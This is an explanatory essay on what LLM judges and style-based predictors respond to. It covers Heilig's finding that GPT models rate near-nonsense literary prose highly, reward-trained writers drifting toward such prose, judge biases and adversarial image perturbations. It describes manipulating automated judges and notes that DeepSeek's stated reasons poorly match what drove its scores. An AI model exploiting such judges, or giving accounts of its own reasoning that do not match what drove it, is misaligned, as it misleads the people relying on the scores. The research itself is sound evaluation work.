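In *Success with Style* (2013), Ashok, Feng and Choi trained classifiers to separate successful books from less successful ones by style. They measured success mainly by downloads from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. For each of eight genres, they took 50 books with many downloads and 50 with few. For adventure stories, "many" meant at least 100 downloads and "few" meant at most 17. No author appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could not do well just by recognising an author.

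The simplest classifier computed a weighted sum of how often each word occurred in a book's first 1,000 sentences. It was right for 84% of the adventure stories, 82% of the love stories and 57% of the short stories, where guessing would score 50%. It averaged 70% across genres. The best average, 73.5%, came from features that recorded how words and phrases combine into sentences. The often-quoted 84% is the highest of 120 results (15 sets of features in eight genres), so it probably overstates how well the method works. It also depends on comparing the most and least downloaded books, and accuracy fell to 73.5% when the researchers moved the two thresholds to 55 and 60 downloads.

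The weights are easy to interpret because each one corresponds to a word. Successful adventure stories more often used "said", "not", connecting words such as "which" and conjunctions like "although", and verbs of thought such as "remembered". Less successful ones had more words for strong emotion and action ("cry", "shout"), extremes ("absolutely", "breathless") and parts of the body ("face", "arm"). Across genres, successful books had more nouns and prepositions and fewer verbs and adverbs.

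Readers can see all of these words, but few would name prepositions as a reason they liked a novel. The differences are also too small to notice while reading. Prepositional phrases made up 12.2% of the phrases in successful books and 11.7% in the others. The two groups also scored almost the same on a standard index of reading difficulty, 9.88 for successful books and 9.80 for the others, although the researchers were surprised to find that successful books were harder to read.

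It is less clear what kind of success the classifiers predicted. People may download an old novel because a teacher assigned it or because its author is famous. Ashok and colleagues expected downloads to reflect literary quality more than popularity. Their classifiers predicted that Dan Brown's bestseller *The Lost Symbol* would be "less successful". That was plainly wrong by sales, but the researchers counted it as arguably correct because critics had disliked the book.

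### How a language model produces a score

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or compare works. The user gives it a prompt containing the story and an instruction, such as rating the literary quality from 1 to 10. Unlike the classifiers for novels, it usually hasn't been trained on a list of books and their download counts.

The model divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Layer after layer, it updates each list using information from other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" come to differ between a story about a river and one about a robbery. At the end it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that "7" gets a probability of 0.5, "8" gets 0.4 and "9" gets 0.1. The program can take the most likely score, 7, or draw one at random. It can also calculate the average:

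expected score = Σ k × p(k) = 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.6

A reasoning model writes an analysis before it scores a story, and the score depends on both the analysis and the story. No step in this process has a separate weight for vocabulary or plot, so to find out whether vocabulary matters, researchers have to change the vocabulary and have the model score the story again.

### High marks for near-nonsense

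Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models judge writing. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked the models many times to rate these versions out of 10 for literary quality.

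The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and later mentions a "fluorescent hum", seemingly combining the body, technology and film noir in a single sentence. The models rated it highly. Heilig published a first experiment of this kind in August 2025, and by March 2026 he had tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They consistently rated nonsense above the plainer text, even with reasoning switched on. OpenAI has since released newer models.

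The Star reports no individual ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. Because Heilig edited the text himself, the models must rely on something he changed, but the added words changed several things at once. They are rare, they have literary or technical associations, and they replace a clear event with a vague mood. The sentence structure also changes. For example, "Photons whispering prayers", from the same test phrase, has no main verb. A further test could add equally rare words from accounting or plumbing, or keep the striking words but arrange them into sentences that make sense.

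Heilig also noticed that GPT had started calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the model to recognise the phrases. His published examples could also have entered the training data, or "literary experiment" may just be a fair description of very odd prose. Whatever the cause, researchers who repeat the test need new phrases.

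Heilig found the same effect outside literature, where adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' evaluation of it. He also found that such effects can pass from one model to the next, since developers increasingly use models to judge other models' output. A writing model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to produce more pseudo-literary prose, much as image generators learned to produce over-saturated pictures.

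### Whether people would do better

Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told AFP in a report carried by The Star that nonsense can "short circuit" a model's rational judgement. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots and biases.

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) compared five-sentence stories by 60 language models and 60 people. By automated measures, the models' stories were stylistically complex but less novel, surprising and diverse than those of average human writers. Experts' ratings generally agreed with these measures. Non-experts and language models both rated the models' stories as more creative than the human ones, so a complex style may raise the ratings given by both groups.

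Other evidence suggests that readers at least notice when a text makes no sense. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated AI-written nonsense poems lower for making sense than AI-written modern poems (1.80 versus 2.49). However, nonsense verse is a playful genre, and people can enjoy a poem they know is nonsense. Neither study asked people to rate Heilig's sentences, which would be the obvious way to test Shevlin's point.

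Even if people turned out to be just as easy to fool, fooling a model would have wider consequences, because thousands of users may rely on the same model, while an editor taken in by grand phrases is only one of many. Anyone who discovers which phrases work on the model can reuse them. Shevlin similarly describes processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions, as "ripe for exploitation".

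### Making famous passages worse

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took five passages of admired prose and made six weaker versions of each by hand. The passages came from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Moëll then asked the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to score all the versions out of 10. The figures for DeepSeek are averages of five runs, while those for a second model, QwQ, come from a single run.

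| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

DeepSeek's written reasoning often included praise for "precise vocabulary" and "word choice" in good passages. Yet simplifying the sentence structure lowered the score about seven times as much as simplifying the vocabulary. The stated reasons poorly reflected how much each feature affected the score, like the reasons students gave for their reactions to the Updike excerpt.

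The losses varied widely between passages. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4, and simpler structure lowered Fitzgerald's by 6.2. Without Fitzgerald, the average loss from simpler structure would be about 1.9 points instead of 2.8. Without Woolf, the average loss from a generic voice would be about 1.5 points instead of 2.3. With only five passages, different books could easily change how rhythm, voice and structure rank.

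The edits also differ in how much they change. In the opening of *Beloved*, the simpler-vocabulary version replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger" but keeps most of the other wording. The generic version rewrites every sentence and introduces the phrase "a malevolent presence", so it changes vocabulary and structure as well as voice. Some of the gap between 0.41 and 2.34 points may therefore reflect the size of the edit. Rhythm and structure overlap even more, because Moëll changed both by breaking long sentences into shorter ones.

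A work's fame may also affect its score. In a separate test on 30 texts, DeepSeek's reasoning included the name of the author or the work for six of them, including four of the five literary passages. *Beloved* is still easy to recognise after a few words are replaced with synonyms, so its reputation may have kept its score from falling. A complete rewrite changes the style and also makes the work harder to recognise, so either change could lower the score.

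Moëll tried to estimate the effect of fame by writing new passages in the style of five famous authors. The originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations are probably worse writing, so recognition likely explains only part of the 1.5-point gap. That is too little to explain a loss of 5.64 points, but it is enough to hide a larger effect of vocabulary. Unpublished passages by skilled writers would give a cleaner result. Moëll also didn't compare DeepSeek with human readers, whose ratings may change just as little when words are replaced with synonyms.

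### How both results can hold

At first sight, Heilig's models strongly favored unusual words, while such words made little difference to the judgments of Moëll's models. This may be partly because the researchers tested different models, but they also started from very different texts. Heilig used three flat sentences about a man in the rain, where a few striking words can stand out because the writing has few other strengths. Moëll used the opening of *Beloved*, which keeps many other qualities when "spiteful" is changed to "mean".

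An invented judge shows how the same feature can matter a lot in one text and hardly at all in another. Suppose that s is the number of signs of literary style in a passage and that

score = 3 + 7 × s / (s + 1)

A plain passage with no such signs scores 3. If unusual vocabulary counts as one sign, adding it raises the score to 6.5. A passage with nine signs scores 9.3, and removing its unusual vocabulary lowers the score only to about 9.2. The judge applies the same rule to both passages, but a researcher who tested the first would report a gain of 3.5 points, while one who tested the second would report a loss of less than 0.1.

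Heilig's and Moëll's results may also conflict less than they seem to. Heilig's nonsense differs from the plain text in rhythm, structure and voice as well as in vocabulary. If GPT responded mainly to an elaborate voice, that would fit Moëll's finding that voice and structure matter more than vocabulary.

Neither experiment separates style from sense. All of Moëll's published examples of weakened prose still make sense, and Heilig's strangest sentences are elaborate and meaningless together. Researchers could write four versions of the same unfamiliar scene:

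- plain and coherent
- plain and incoherent
- elaborate and coherent
- elaborate and incoherent

If a judge gave both elaborate versions high marks and both plain ones low marks, it would be responding to style and largely ignoring coherence. If it gave only the elaborate, coherent version a high mark, it would be requiring both qualities.

### How often judges agree with people

A language model could have odd tastes and still agree with readers about most stories. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) found that three language models' assessments of creative writing had almost no correlation with those of experts. Later models write far better, but that doesn't guarantee that they are better judges of writing.

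*Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a test in which a model sees two texts and has to pick the one that human annotators preferred. It contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and fiction to advertising copy. The researchers first removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the instructions. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

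The researchers compared LLM judges with reward models trained on people's choices between texts. Most reward models give each text a single number, r. The usual formula for turning two such numbers into a prediction is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For example, if A's number is one higher than B's, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Other reward models, which the researchers call generative, write an analysis before they choose.

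| Type of model | Models tested | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% |
| All reward models | 7 | 58.2% |
| Reward models that output only a number | 4 | 52.7% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | about 65% |

The score of 53.9% is poor in practice, but the paper is slightly too harsh in describing it as indistinguishable from guessing, because guessing on 1,800 pairs would usually score between 48% and 52%. On every pair, at least two of the three annotators agreed with the label, so one picked at random would match it at least 67% of the time. The best LLM judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% on the English pairs. The judges also included Claude 4 Opus, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025 but no longer are.

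The paper's summary gives the accuracy of generative reward models as 81.8%, but only one model reached that figure, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%. So writing out an analysis may help, but it isn't enough for high accuracy. Two of the models that output only a number have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error, so their average is uncertain.

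The researchers also emphasise that accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% depending on the model and genre. Both figures are for Chinese poetry, where they would match two and nine correct answers out of only 11 pairs. Differences that large can easily occur by chance in such a small set.

Still, the overall result is informative because the researchers compared competent texts with each other. They report that reward models reach 95% on a standard benchmark that tests for problems such as factual errors and unsafe answers, but lose most of their advantage over chance on these pairs. This suggests that the models learned to detect mistakes much better than to recognise good writing. Length may remain as a clue, since the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

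### Higher marks for AI-written stories

All the texts in WritingPreferenceBench came from language models, so it can't show whether judges treat human writing differently. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of short fiction, with 100 stories by five language models. People and an LLM judge rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities without being told who wrote them.

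| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People rated AI and human-written stories similarly, giving AI stories clearly higher marks only for authenticity and elaboration (how detailed and developed a story is). The LLM judge gave AI stories significantly higher marks on all eleven qualities. On average, AI stories scored about 0.40 points higher than human-written ones with the LLM judge and 0.14 points higher with people.

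For creativity, however, the gap is about a tenth of a point for both. The judge's result looks more decisive because it gave the top mark to every AI story and nearly every human story. If it gave each story one whole-number mark, an average of 4.90 means at most ten of the 100 human stories got less than 5. Whatever its bias, such a judge is of little use to an editor because it doesn't distinguish between most of the stories.

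The judge also ranked the human-written stories differently than people did. Agreement was strongest for elaboration, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and were unrelated to its own surprise ratings.

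One possible cue is how predictable the words are. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which they calculate from the probability p that a language model gives to each of a text's N tokens:

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20, and stock phrases lower it. Tutone and colleagues calculated perplexity with the same model that judged the stories, and its marks for all eleven qualities, even originality and novelty, tended to fall as perplexity rose. People's ratings of most qualities also tended to fall, but only weakly.

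Language models tend to write text that is predictable to language models, so a preference for predictable text could explain part of the advantage for AI stories. But AI stories also differ in detail, polish and structure, so their advantage doesn't show that the judge relies on perplexity. Heilig's results also fit this explanation poorly, since a sentence about a haemorrhaging corpus and a cryptographic hash is presumably hard to predict. Predictability may help among ordinary stories, while a dense cluster of literary words has a separate effect. Measuring the perplexity of Heilig's sentences would be a simple first check.

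### The name of the author

The preference for AI writing appears when the judge isn't told who wrote the story. Authorship labels can shift judgments towards human writing. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an attribution bias in which both people and AI models judge literary style more favourably when told that a human wrote it. In tests with identical stories, language models also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as joint human-AI work than to those labelled as AI-written.

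A judge can have both biases. It may give a polished AI story a high mark for its style, then give it a lower mark if the prompt says that an AI wrote it. Which bias matters more depends on what the judge receives. A competition that removes names would be exposed mainly to the bias toward polished AI style, while a magazine that includes a declaration of AI use with each submission would also be exposed to the bias against stories labeled as AI-written.

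Researchers can easily test the effect of an authorship label because they can change it without changing the story, which is true of few other features in this field. The 14 AI evaluators in *The human-authorship halo* cited clarity and coherence as reasons much more often than word choice or sound. Clarity and coherence are qualities of the text, so they can't explain why the same text gets a different mark under a different label.

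### Which of these cues people can name

An author's name and a passage's fame are the easiest cues to describe, and a language model can use either as a shortcut when judging a story. Users can remove the name cue by hiding authors' names and reduce the effect of fame by testing models on unpublished work.

People can also name word categories, sentence length and the amount of detail. These features are harder to class as low-level or high-level than those of pictures. A program can count body-part words from a list without understanding the story, but the words have meanings, unlike a patch of colour. This ambiguity hardly matters for explaining a score. A writer who learns that a language model scores stories higher when they contain bodily references and technical jargon knows what to add, and an editor knows what to look out for.

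Voice is harder to interpret. Readers can often tell Woolf from a bland paraphrase, but having a word for the difference doesn't show how to measure it or how to change it without also changing the sentences. Moëll could have one researcher describe what makes a voice distinctive and another edit new passages using only that description. If the judge's scores changed as predicted, "voice" would be an explanation and not just a label for whatever the rewriting removed.

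Perplexity has an exact formula, and anyone can grasp the idea of predictable wording, but readers can't see the probabilities that a particular model assigns. They might notice a large difference in predictability between a cliché and a strange phrase but miss a small one between two polished paragraphs. Researchers could test this by showing people pairs of texts and asking which is more predictable. If people couldn't tell, even after seeing careful examples, and the difference still changed the judge's score, then predictability at that level of detail would be a candidate for a feature people can't perceive.

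It still isn't clear why the models give nonsense high marks. Each element of the nonsense can be described in ordinary terms, but researchers don't know which combination the models respond to, or how much sense a text can lose before its score falls. This is not strong evidence of a feature people cannot interpret, because straightforward experiments could narrow down the answer. Researchers could replace one category of words at a time in Heilig's sentences, ask people to describe what the high-scoring versions share, and use that description to write new sentences for the models to score.

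## Predictive image patterns that people cannot see

None of the predictors described so far has turned out to use a feature that clearly predicts success but that people cannot perceive. The best evidence that such features exist comes from object recognition, where a network identifies the object in a photograph, such as a cat or a truck. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to the pixels can make a network confidently give a wrong answer. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

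To make an adversarial example, a program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's output, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a chosen wrong class. It repeats this many times while keeping the total change below a limit. Many researchers regarded these examples as quirks of the networks, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they can exploit patterns that people cannot see but that do distinguish the classes in ordinary photographs.

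### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

Now suppose that someone makes the most damaging change, δ, that the limit allows to each picture:

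robust usefulness = average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ)

A non-robust feature helps identify the class of an unaltered picture, but a small change to the picture can make the feature indicate the wrong class.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be both useful and invisible. Each picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255, and a fixed pattern marks half of the pixels "plus" and half "minus". In cat pictures, the plus pixels are on average half a level brighter than usual and the minus pixels half a level darker. In dog pictures, the reverse is true. Other differences between pictures add random variation to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 50 levels.

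Nobody could see a difference of half a level, but a program can detect it by adding up the deviations of the plus pixels and subtracting those of the minus pixels. The total averages 5,000 for cats and −5,000 for dogs. Most of the random variation cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of 5,000, so the sign of the total gives the right class 84% of the time. The scaled feature has a usefulness of 0.71.

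If someone then shifts every pixel by two levels against the pattern, the total moves by 20,000, or 2.83 on the scaled feature. The robust usefulness is 0.71 − 2.83 = −2.12, and the program gets almost every picture wrong. A feature that measures the shape of the ears might have a usefulness of 0.8, and the same tiny change might shift it by only 0.1, leaving a robust usefulness of 0.7.

### Training on labels that look wrong

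Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to recognise objects. One of their collections was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained a network on the photographs in the usual way.
2. They assigned each training photograph a new class. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they always took the next class in the list, so that every cat became a "deer".
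3. They altered each photograph slightly so that the network would put it in the new class. The limit on CIFAR-10 allowed a change of about two levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the picture.
4. They replaced the correct label with the new one.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered, relabelled photographs.
6. They tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong, with pictures of cats labelled "deer". The table shows how often the networks classified ordinary photographs correctly.

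| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Nine animal groups from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next class as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 categories in the nine groups are dogs, so always answering "dog" might score about 58%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels.

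The next-class version is the stronger test because a network that learned from the animals' shapes would call test cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network was right 43.7% of the time and answered with the next class only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the invisible changes than from the animals' shapes.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers made the changes with a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network should rely much less on non-robust features. A new network trained on those pictures was right 5.8% of the time and predicted the next class 65.5% of the time.

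The next-class version also helps with a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that a mixture of ear shape and meaningless noise would meet the definition, even though the noise predicts nothing. But if only the noise had been altered and not the ears, a new network would have learned to label cats as "deer", and it did not.

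Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentioned only ears and whiskers, for example, would leave out part of what the network uses.

### Leaks and quirks

Some of the accuracy with random labels may come from faint versions of visible features. Changing a picture towards "frog" may add a little green, for example, and with random labels nothing in the training set contradicts that clue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple model that could use only robust features. It was right 23.5% of the time after training on the random-label pictures, well above guessing, but only 6.8% of the time after training on the next-class pictures. The gap is another reason to give the next-class result more weight.

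Other adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others of the same design. The changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time. Adversarial examples made in the usual way fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with the new changes, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, which indicates that the changes contained no useful information about the classes.

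Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. This answers the main objection, but Nakkiran also repeated the experiment with the usual kind of changes. Under one limit on the size of those changes, the new network gave the correct class 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4% of the time. The network still learned something from the invisible patterns, but they did not outweigh the visible ones as they had in the original experiment.

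Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the quirks are. They altered CIFAR-10 pictures to fool one network and measured how much the same changes affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A change that hardly affected the others probably exploited a quirk.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Successful changes that hardly affected the other networks |
|---|---|
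| 1 level out of 255 | 64.3% |
| 3 levels | 39.6% |
| 5 levels | 14.5% |
| 8 levels | 0.2% |

The faintest changes are therefore the most likely to be quirks, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that several networks have learned. But people may be able to see the larger changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people that used a change of eight levels as its example of a highly altered picture, and a change of one level to show that a change can be hard to detect. The patterns that are both shared by networks and imperceptible to people probably lie in a fairly narrow range of sizes.

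Whether a network can use non-robust features also depends on how it is trained. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, took such features from a network trained with labels and tested whether other training methods could use them. On the Tiny-ImageNet image collection, a network trained with labels on these features reached 64.5% of the accuracy it got from ordinary photographs. A network that first learned without labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, reached only 7.4%. With robust features, the two networks reached 88.0% and 77.5%.

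Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They show that these patterns carry over poorly to networks trained in other ways, but those networks may have non-robust features of their own. This matters for predictors of creative success because many use CLIP, and the study's main comparison did not include CLIP's training method.

### What people can pick up

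People may be more sensitive to these patterns than they realise. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 strange images that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. They also did better than chance with images that looked like television static.

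But most of these images were visibly odd, such as a golden blob that looks somewhat like a bagel, so the experiments provide little evidence about imperceptible changes. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that the agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on the images and the design of the experiment.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much fainter changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. If the photograph showed an omelette, for instance, the researchers might have altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck.

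When the changes were at most two levels out of 255, people chose the copy that matched the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the changes chose the matching copy 85.3% of the time. The human effect is small but statistically reliable. People would get the same result if they responded to the pattern in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest. General blurring or distortion can't easily explain the effect, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on the question.

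These results make the distinction between unnamed and imperceptible features less clear. People took the changes for noise, if they noticed them at all, yet the changes slightly influenced their choices. Some of the patterns can also be partly described. When Veerabadran and colleagues compared changes made by two types of network, people tended to prefer those that contained stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. The researchers ask whether similar changes could make a face look more trustworthy, but they did not test this. The omelette results also do not show that such changes would make a photograph more likeable.

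### How networks and people organise images

Features that are not faint can also be hard to interpret. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared the properties that people and networks use to judge similarity. They had 4.7 million human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out, and they calculated the choices that the object-recognition network VGG16 would make. They then found a short list of dimensions that could explain each set of choices, with 68 for people and 70 for the network.

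People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or combined meaning with appearance. Raters found only about 9% of the network's dimensions unclear, compared with 7% of people's. But a clear label could be misleading. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, yet it was also high for cages and mesh and low for some animals. People and the network often made the same choice using different dimensions, so a predictor can agree with people without relying on the same properties.

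A larger comparison found many more dimensions that people could not interpret. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) described each of 162 networks with 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other networks. For a sample of 1,059 dimensions, people looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values and said whether they shared a meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the dimensions most specific to one network, but only 4% of the most widely shared ones.

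The uninterpretable dimensions had more than a minor effect on how the networks grouped images. How much a dimension contributed to its network's grouping had almost no correlation (0.01) with how widely it was shared. A predictor built on an embedding could therefore give a lot of weight to properties that people struggle to describe.

Still, looking at 64 pictures once gives a person little chance to describe a feature. Someone who could also see pictures with low values for that feature, or edit a picture and watch the value change, might find a description. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of dividing up an embedding may reveal more structure in the dimensions specific to one network. The safest conclusion is that many of these dimensions are unnamed, which doesn't mean people can't understand them.

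Dimensions that fewer networks share are also less useful for predicting people's judgements. When Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions in half, the more widely shared half predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices and the less shared half predicted 37%. Guessing would get 33%. The less shared dimensions may also be less useful for predicting what people like, but that needs a separate test.

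*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that fine-tuning networks on human similarity judgements brings their visual representations closer to people's. Training networks to resist tiny image changes may help too. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) examined network models of human visual cortex using changes too faint for people to notice, and found brain-like response patterns only in the models trained this way.

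### From recognising objects to predicting success

Changes that people hardly notice can alter the scores of image-quality models, which estimate how clean or distorted a picture looks. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a single noise pattern that raises these scores whatever the picture shows, and a later method that fits the noise to each picture. *BiRQA* (2026) proposes a way to train quality models to resist such manipulation.

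Similar tests on predictors of aesthetic ratings, clicks or sales are hard to find. The LAION aesthetic predictor is probably vulnerable to patterns people cannot see, because it uses CLIP embeddings, and Ramos and colleagues found that these contain traces of image processing that is often invisible. The over-saturated pictures from reward training are not evidence of this vulnerability, because people can easily see their faults.

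Even if adding noise can change a picture's score, the scores of ordinary pictures may not depend on that noise. A pattern may explain very little of the variation among ordinary scores and still raise a score considerably when someone adds far more of it than ordinary pictures contain, as with saturation in the invented example about image generators. Some patterns may be too faint to see even in that larger amount.

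Object-recognition networks can do without most of these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues report that a network trained to resist tiny changes to images correctly classified 90.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 95.3% for a standard network. The patterns alone can teach a network a good deal, but visible features carry much of the same information.

Patterns that people cannot see may matter less for creative success than for object recognition. The fine pattern in a cat's fur can be a genuine sign that a photograph shows a cat, even if nobody notices it. But a rating comes from a person who looked at the picture, and a pattern that the person cannot perceive can hardly cause the rating, apart from small effects like the one that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. The pattern can still predict the rating as a shortcut, for example if it is a trace of a good camera.

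Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment to find out. They would make imperceptible changes to rated photographs until an aesthetic predictor gave the disliked ones high scores and the popular ones low scores. They would then swap the ratings to match, train a new predictor on the altered photographs and test it on ordinary ones. If its scores rose with people's real ratings, imperceptible patterns would carry information about what people like. If its scores fell as the real ratings rose, the new predictor would have learned mainly from what people can see. Repeating the experiment with photographs taken on one camera model and compressed in the same way would show whether any such information came only from differences in cameras or compression.

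## Finding and naming what a predictor uses

Liu and Wagemans started from a list of named concepts and located each one in an embedding, so their method could not find a feature that was not on the list. Other researchers start from what a model has learned, produce or collect examples that show it, and then look for words to describe it.

### Turning memorability up and down

*GANalyze* (Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, 2019) studied MemNet, a network that predicts how likely people are to remember a picture. Memorable pictures are not necessarily successful, but memory is easy to test, and the researchers also applied their method to an aesthetic predictor.

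They paired MemNet with BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers, z, and a category such as "cheeseburger" into a realistic picture. Training looked for a single direction, θ, in the space of those lists that would change MemNet's score by any chosen amount, α. It did this by minimising the average of

[score of G(z + αθ) − (score of G(z) + α)]²

where G is the generator. The category stays fixed, so the method cannot raise a score by replacing a field with a person. The researchers then made five versions of each of 1,500 generated pictures, with α running from −0.2 to 0.2.

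The versions with higher scores tended to show a larger, more central subject with a rounder or squarer outline. They were also brighter, more colourful and often redder, with less clutter, and dogs sometimes had more prominent eyes. Anyone can see these changes. The researchers measured all of them except the eyes and confirmed that they increased with α.

Next they tested memory by having online workers watch series of 215 pictures, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and press a key when one reappeared. Recognition rose with each increase in α. The odds of recognising a repeated picture slightly more than doubled from the lowest α to the highest. For example, if people recognised 60% of the least memorable versions, they would recognise about 76% of the most memorable. In another test, workers found all the versions about equally hard to tell from real photographs, so differences in realism probably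 don't explain the result.

The visible changes occurred together, so it is harder to say which of them helped. No single measured property predicted recognition as well as α did. To test the size of the subject separately, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained a new direction to enlarge it. Memory improved again, but the odds of recognition rose by only about a fifth across the whole range. They matched the amount of enlargement by eye, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a bigger subject is only part of what makes these pictures memorable.

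When the researchers replaced MemNet with an aesthetic predictor, the pictures changed in depth of field, colours and lighting. This is less of a discovery, because the predictor has layers designed to estimate such attributes. The researchers tested these pictures in the memory game and found a smaller effect, but they do not report asking people whether the pictures had become more beautiful.

*Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) extends the method by looking for several directions per property instead of one, and reports larger changes in the scores. *CogBlender* (2026) offers similar controls for text-to-image generators, covering memorability and three dimensions of emotion.

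One weakness of the original study is that the researchers named the changes themselves. People who look at pairs of pictures for long enough may find a pattern that reflects their own expectations.

### Faces and jail decisions

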